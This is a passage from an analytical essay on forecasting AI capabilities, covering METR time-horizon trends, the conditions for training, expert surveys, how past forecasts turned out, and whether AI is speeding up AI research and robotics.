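| 3.2 months (10% shorter) | about 5,900 hours |
| 3.6 months | about 3,500 hours |
| 4.0 months (10% longer) | about 2,200 hours |
| 7 months | about 330 hours |

According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR originally found an average doubling time of 7 months for 2019 to 2025. ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long tasks take people and found that the doubling time changed by no more than 10%. He could not test for one possible bias, which is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest professionals. If it did, the true doubling time could be different.

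The human times are also least reliable for the long tasks. In January 2026, METR had measured times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian criticise how METR converts human time into difficulty, but they do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially. Neither their analysis nor METR's uses release dates to estimate the horizons, so exponential growth is not built into either method.

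If the trend held, the best model at the end of 2028 would have about an even chance of completing a self-contained software project that would take a skilled newcomer nearly two years. The project would need complete instructions and a test for success. If the chance of success fell with project length as in the earlier example, where β was 1, the model would have an 80% chance of completing a project that would take the newcomer about 860 hours.

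METR expects horizons for different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude, so the forecast would not mean that a model could do every job for two years. METR also treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as one long task.

A 3,456-hour horizon would also be very hard to check. To measure it in the usual way, METR would have to pay several professionals to spend nearly two years on each of many projects, and the models would be long out of date before the professionals finished.

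### Do the conditions for training exist?

Many tasks have no useful series of scores, but a forecaster can still ask whether developers have plenty of examples, an automatic way to mark attempts, and somewhere for the model to practise cheaply. Reinforcement learning needs all three to work well. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an MIT Technology Review report that such training is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm.

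METR's newer tasks fit this pattern. METR asked models to design tests of AI that its researchers would want to use, and the researchers considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The conditions differ greatly between the tasks in question:

| Task | Examples | Automatic marking | Cheap practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code, proving theorems | plentiful | yes | yes |
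| Counting or tracing lines in pictures | a program can draw any number | yes, for drawn pictures | yes |
| Predicting what happens next in a video | plentiful | partly, since the next frames are known | yes |
| Inferring what people in a scene intend | plentiful pictures, few reliable answers | hardly | yes |
| Handling objects in homes | scarce | partly | no |
| Judging research proposals | scarce | no | no |

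This approach is based on the causes of progress, so it can help identify when a trend in one field won't carry over to another. But it is better at predicting the order in which AI will master tasks than the dates. Counting has met all three conditions for years, yet GPT-6 Astra got only 27.5% of HumanSightBench's counting questions right in three tries. Perhaps developers had little reason to train for it, or practice on drawn pictures doesn't help enough with real ones.

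AI systems can also get better at tasks that no program can mark. Chatbots learned to hold a conversation mainly by predicting text and then from people's ratings of their answers. The lack of a marking program is a reason to expect slower progress on a task, but it doesn't rule progress out.

### Asking experts

Experts can weigh evidence that charts leave out, such as a promising method that nobody has yet tried on a large scale, and can give dates for tasks that have never had a benchmark. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the largest survey of its kind, asked 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 about many specific tasks. It reports at least a 50% chance by 2028 that AI could build a payment-processing website from scratch, download and further train a language model on its own, and write a song indistinguishable from a new one by a popular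 musician. Given what models now do in METR's tests, AI can very probably do the two software tasks already.

The researchers also estimated a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform people at every possible task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put this date at 2060. When the researchers were asked instead about automating every occupation, the 50% date was 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the 69-year gap is hard to justify. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists these framing effects among the main weaknesses of surveys. It also warns that the researchers who take part may be more optimistic than average about what their field can achieve.

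Forecasts are easier to check when they give probabilities for precise tasks. *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives one task an 80% chance of being done by the end of the year and a harder one a 20% chance, in each of five areas. One of the 80% tasks was to play Pokémon, or another game about as hard, at least as well as an average ten-year-old. If the probabilities are right, about four of the five easier tasks and about one of the five harder ones should be done by the end of the year.

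A forecasting record is hard to judge when the predictions were made without probabilities. The State of AI Report, an annual review, has graded 69 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2025 and counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. That 48% success rate would be excellent if the predicted events had seemed unlikely at the time, but bad if they had seemed almost certain.

### How forecasts have turned out

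In October 2026 Todd checked 18 months of AI forecasts and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, were among the furthest off, along with the general public. AI experts did better but were still too slow. Many of the predictions come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which Todd joined in August 2025:

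| What they forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard maths problems | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, competitive programming | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd, higher than most) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR time horizon at 80% success | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
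| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. AI was solving such problems by autumn 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of doing so by the end of 2027.

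Company leaders were the main group whose forecasts were too optimistic, though only slightly. Todd estimates that advances they said would take six months took six to eighteen months. Forecasters who expected little effect on employment or economic growth by now were right.

Some forecasters were nearly right about 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares survey forecasts for the end of that year with the results. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, which tests whether AI can operate a computer, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The biggest miss was on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity problems, where the median was 20 points too low. LEAP's forecasts for 2026, by contrast, fell far behind the results. A year of faster progress may explain the difference, and so may the different respondents.

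Even people who follow AI closely can quickly find their forecasts out of date. On 14 January, Cotra, a researcher at METR, made predictions about AI software engineering for the whole of 2026, and by February thought them much too conservative.

Almost all of these results concern mathematics, programming or money. The record for perception and robots is different. Hans Moravec explained why perception is hard for machines, but he still expected computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010, according to The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026). In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road within about a year. Seven years later, in June 2026, Waymo recalled a fleet of about 3,800 robotaxis.

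Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. He has since admitted that he was wrong (Bolt, 2026, *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*). His forecast was less wrong about perception than about jobs. By 2024 an AI system was beating radiologists at finding prostate cancer under experimental conditions, though not when the radiologists had the information they normally use. Radiologists also choose which scans to take, compare them with a patient's history and discuss the results with other doctors, so a forecast that AI will read scans better than they do can be right even if the forecast that it will replace them is wrong.

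These forecasts are famous partly because they failed, and the Archive lists only forecasts that have failed or are still open, so these examples don't show how often such forecasts go wrong. They do suggest that the lesson of Todd's review, to expect more than most forecasters do, may not hold for machines that have to see and act in the physical world.

### The argument for "soon"

Todd's review is part of a wider case that AI should soon be able to perform the remaining tasks if current trends continue. Measured gaps between AI and people have closed quickly, developers keep increasing their effort and efficiency, and AI now speeds up AI research.

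There is strong evidence that AI systems can catch up with human performance quickly. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of its annual AI Index, reports that the best score on OSWorld, a computer-use test, rose from about 12% to 66.3% in a year. Epoch AI later reported a score of 72.6%, level with the human baseline. On ARC-AGI-3, which tests systems on unfamiliar games, the best score rose from below 1% to 100% in eight months.

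One objection is that developers train towards whatever gap a benchmark reveals. The speed-up that Epoch AI found was mostly in programming and mathematics, which companies had targeted. It did not appear on WeirdML V2, which tests unusual machine-learning problems in a set-up that recent training had not focused on, though Epoch AI cautions that it had too little earlier data on that test to be sure. Clock reading also lagged. In the AI Index, the best model read 50.6% of analogue clocks correctly, compared with about 90% for people, when models were already winning gold medals in mathematics.

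There are two good replies to this objection. First, AI systems have improved on some tests that developers could not have trained for directly. For instance, GPT-6 Astra already existed when Guo and colleagues published Humanity's Sixth Sense, and it scored far above GPT-5.6 Sol. Second, if developers can close almost any gap they choose to measure, the publication of a test of counting or clock reading is a reason to expect AI to improve at that skill. The objection would then apply mainly to abilities that nobody has measured or that benchmarks measure poorly.

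Growth in effort and efficiency is harder to dispute. In March 2025 Todd argued that four sources of progress would keep working through 2028: initial training on data, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning before answering, and better harnesses. In October 2026 he found that all four still were. Critics mostly accept that benchmark scores will keep rising but doubt that they reflect real-world ability, because benchmark tasks are tidier than real ones. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues on these grounds against using time horizons to predict the replacement of office workers. There is a similar gap in robotics, where Stanford HAI reports 89.4% success on a set of simulated tasks but only 12% on real household tasks, though the tasks and robots differ.

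Naam has the most direct evidence, a 33-fold gap between the time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks and those in OpenAI's internal work. Someone who expects AI to do messy work soon can reply that real work would be only about 18 months behind, since a 33-fold gap is about five doublings at 3.6 months each. METR's finding that other fields show similar exponential trends, though at different levels, supports that reply.

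But the delay stays at 18 months only if both horizons grow at the same rate. Naam finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations did, so real work was falling further behind. Four months is a short period, and the way he converts benchmark scores into horizons could exaggerate the difference. The best single thing to watch to settle the dispute is probably whether this gap keeps widening.

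Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, largely because organisations take a long time to reorganise around a new technology. This could be true even if AI can perform most cognitive tasks by 2028.

Evidence that AI speeds up AI research has recently improved. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on unusual access to the company. Its main conclusion, as summarised by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. "RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which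 then do the same. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

The assessment is hard for outsiders to check. METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR had no decisive evidence that AI caused the acceleration. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, now expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he did. He thinks the doubling rules out the view that a shortage of computing power was already holding research back severely. A shortage could still slow research later, when AI produces more ideas than the available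 computers can test.

Faster research runs into a further obstacle in robotics, because physical data is slow to gather. A model can write many programs in the time a robot takes to fold one shirt. Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a "100,000-year data gap" between what language models learn from and what robots have. A company with 1,000 robots, each working 20 hours a day, would need about 120 years to record 100,000 years of data. With 100,000 robots, it would need about 14 months, though someone would first have to build and house the robots, and then keep them in repair.

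Researchers who expect faster progress reply that robots may need far less data. V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from internet video and needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to pick up and place objects in new laboratories. Better simulators could also replace some of the practice, and faster AI research would help with both approaches. These arguments are reasonable, but tidying a stranger's kitchen is still much harder than picking up a cup in a laboratory. The shortage of robot data matters much less for tasks that involve only looking, since the internet holds far more pictures and video than any person could view.
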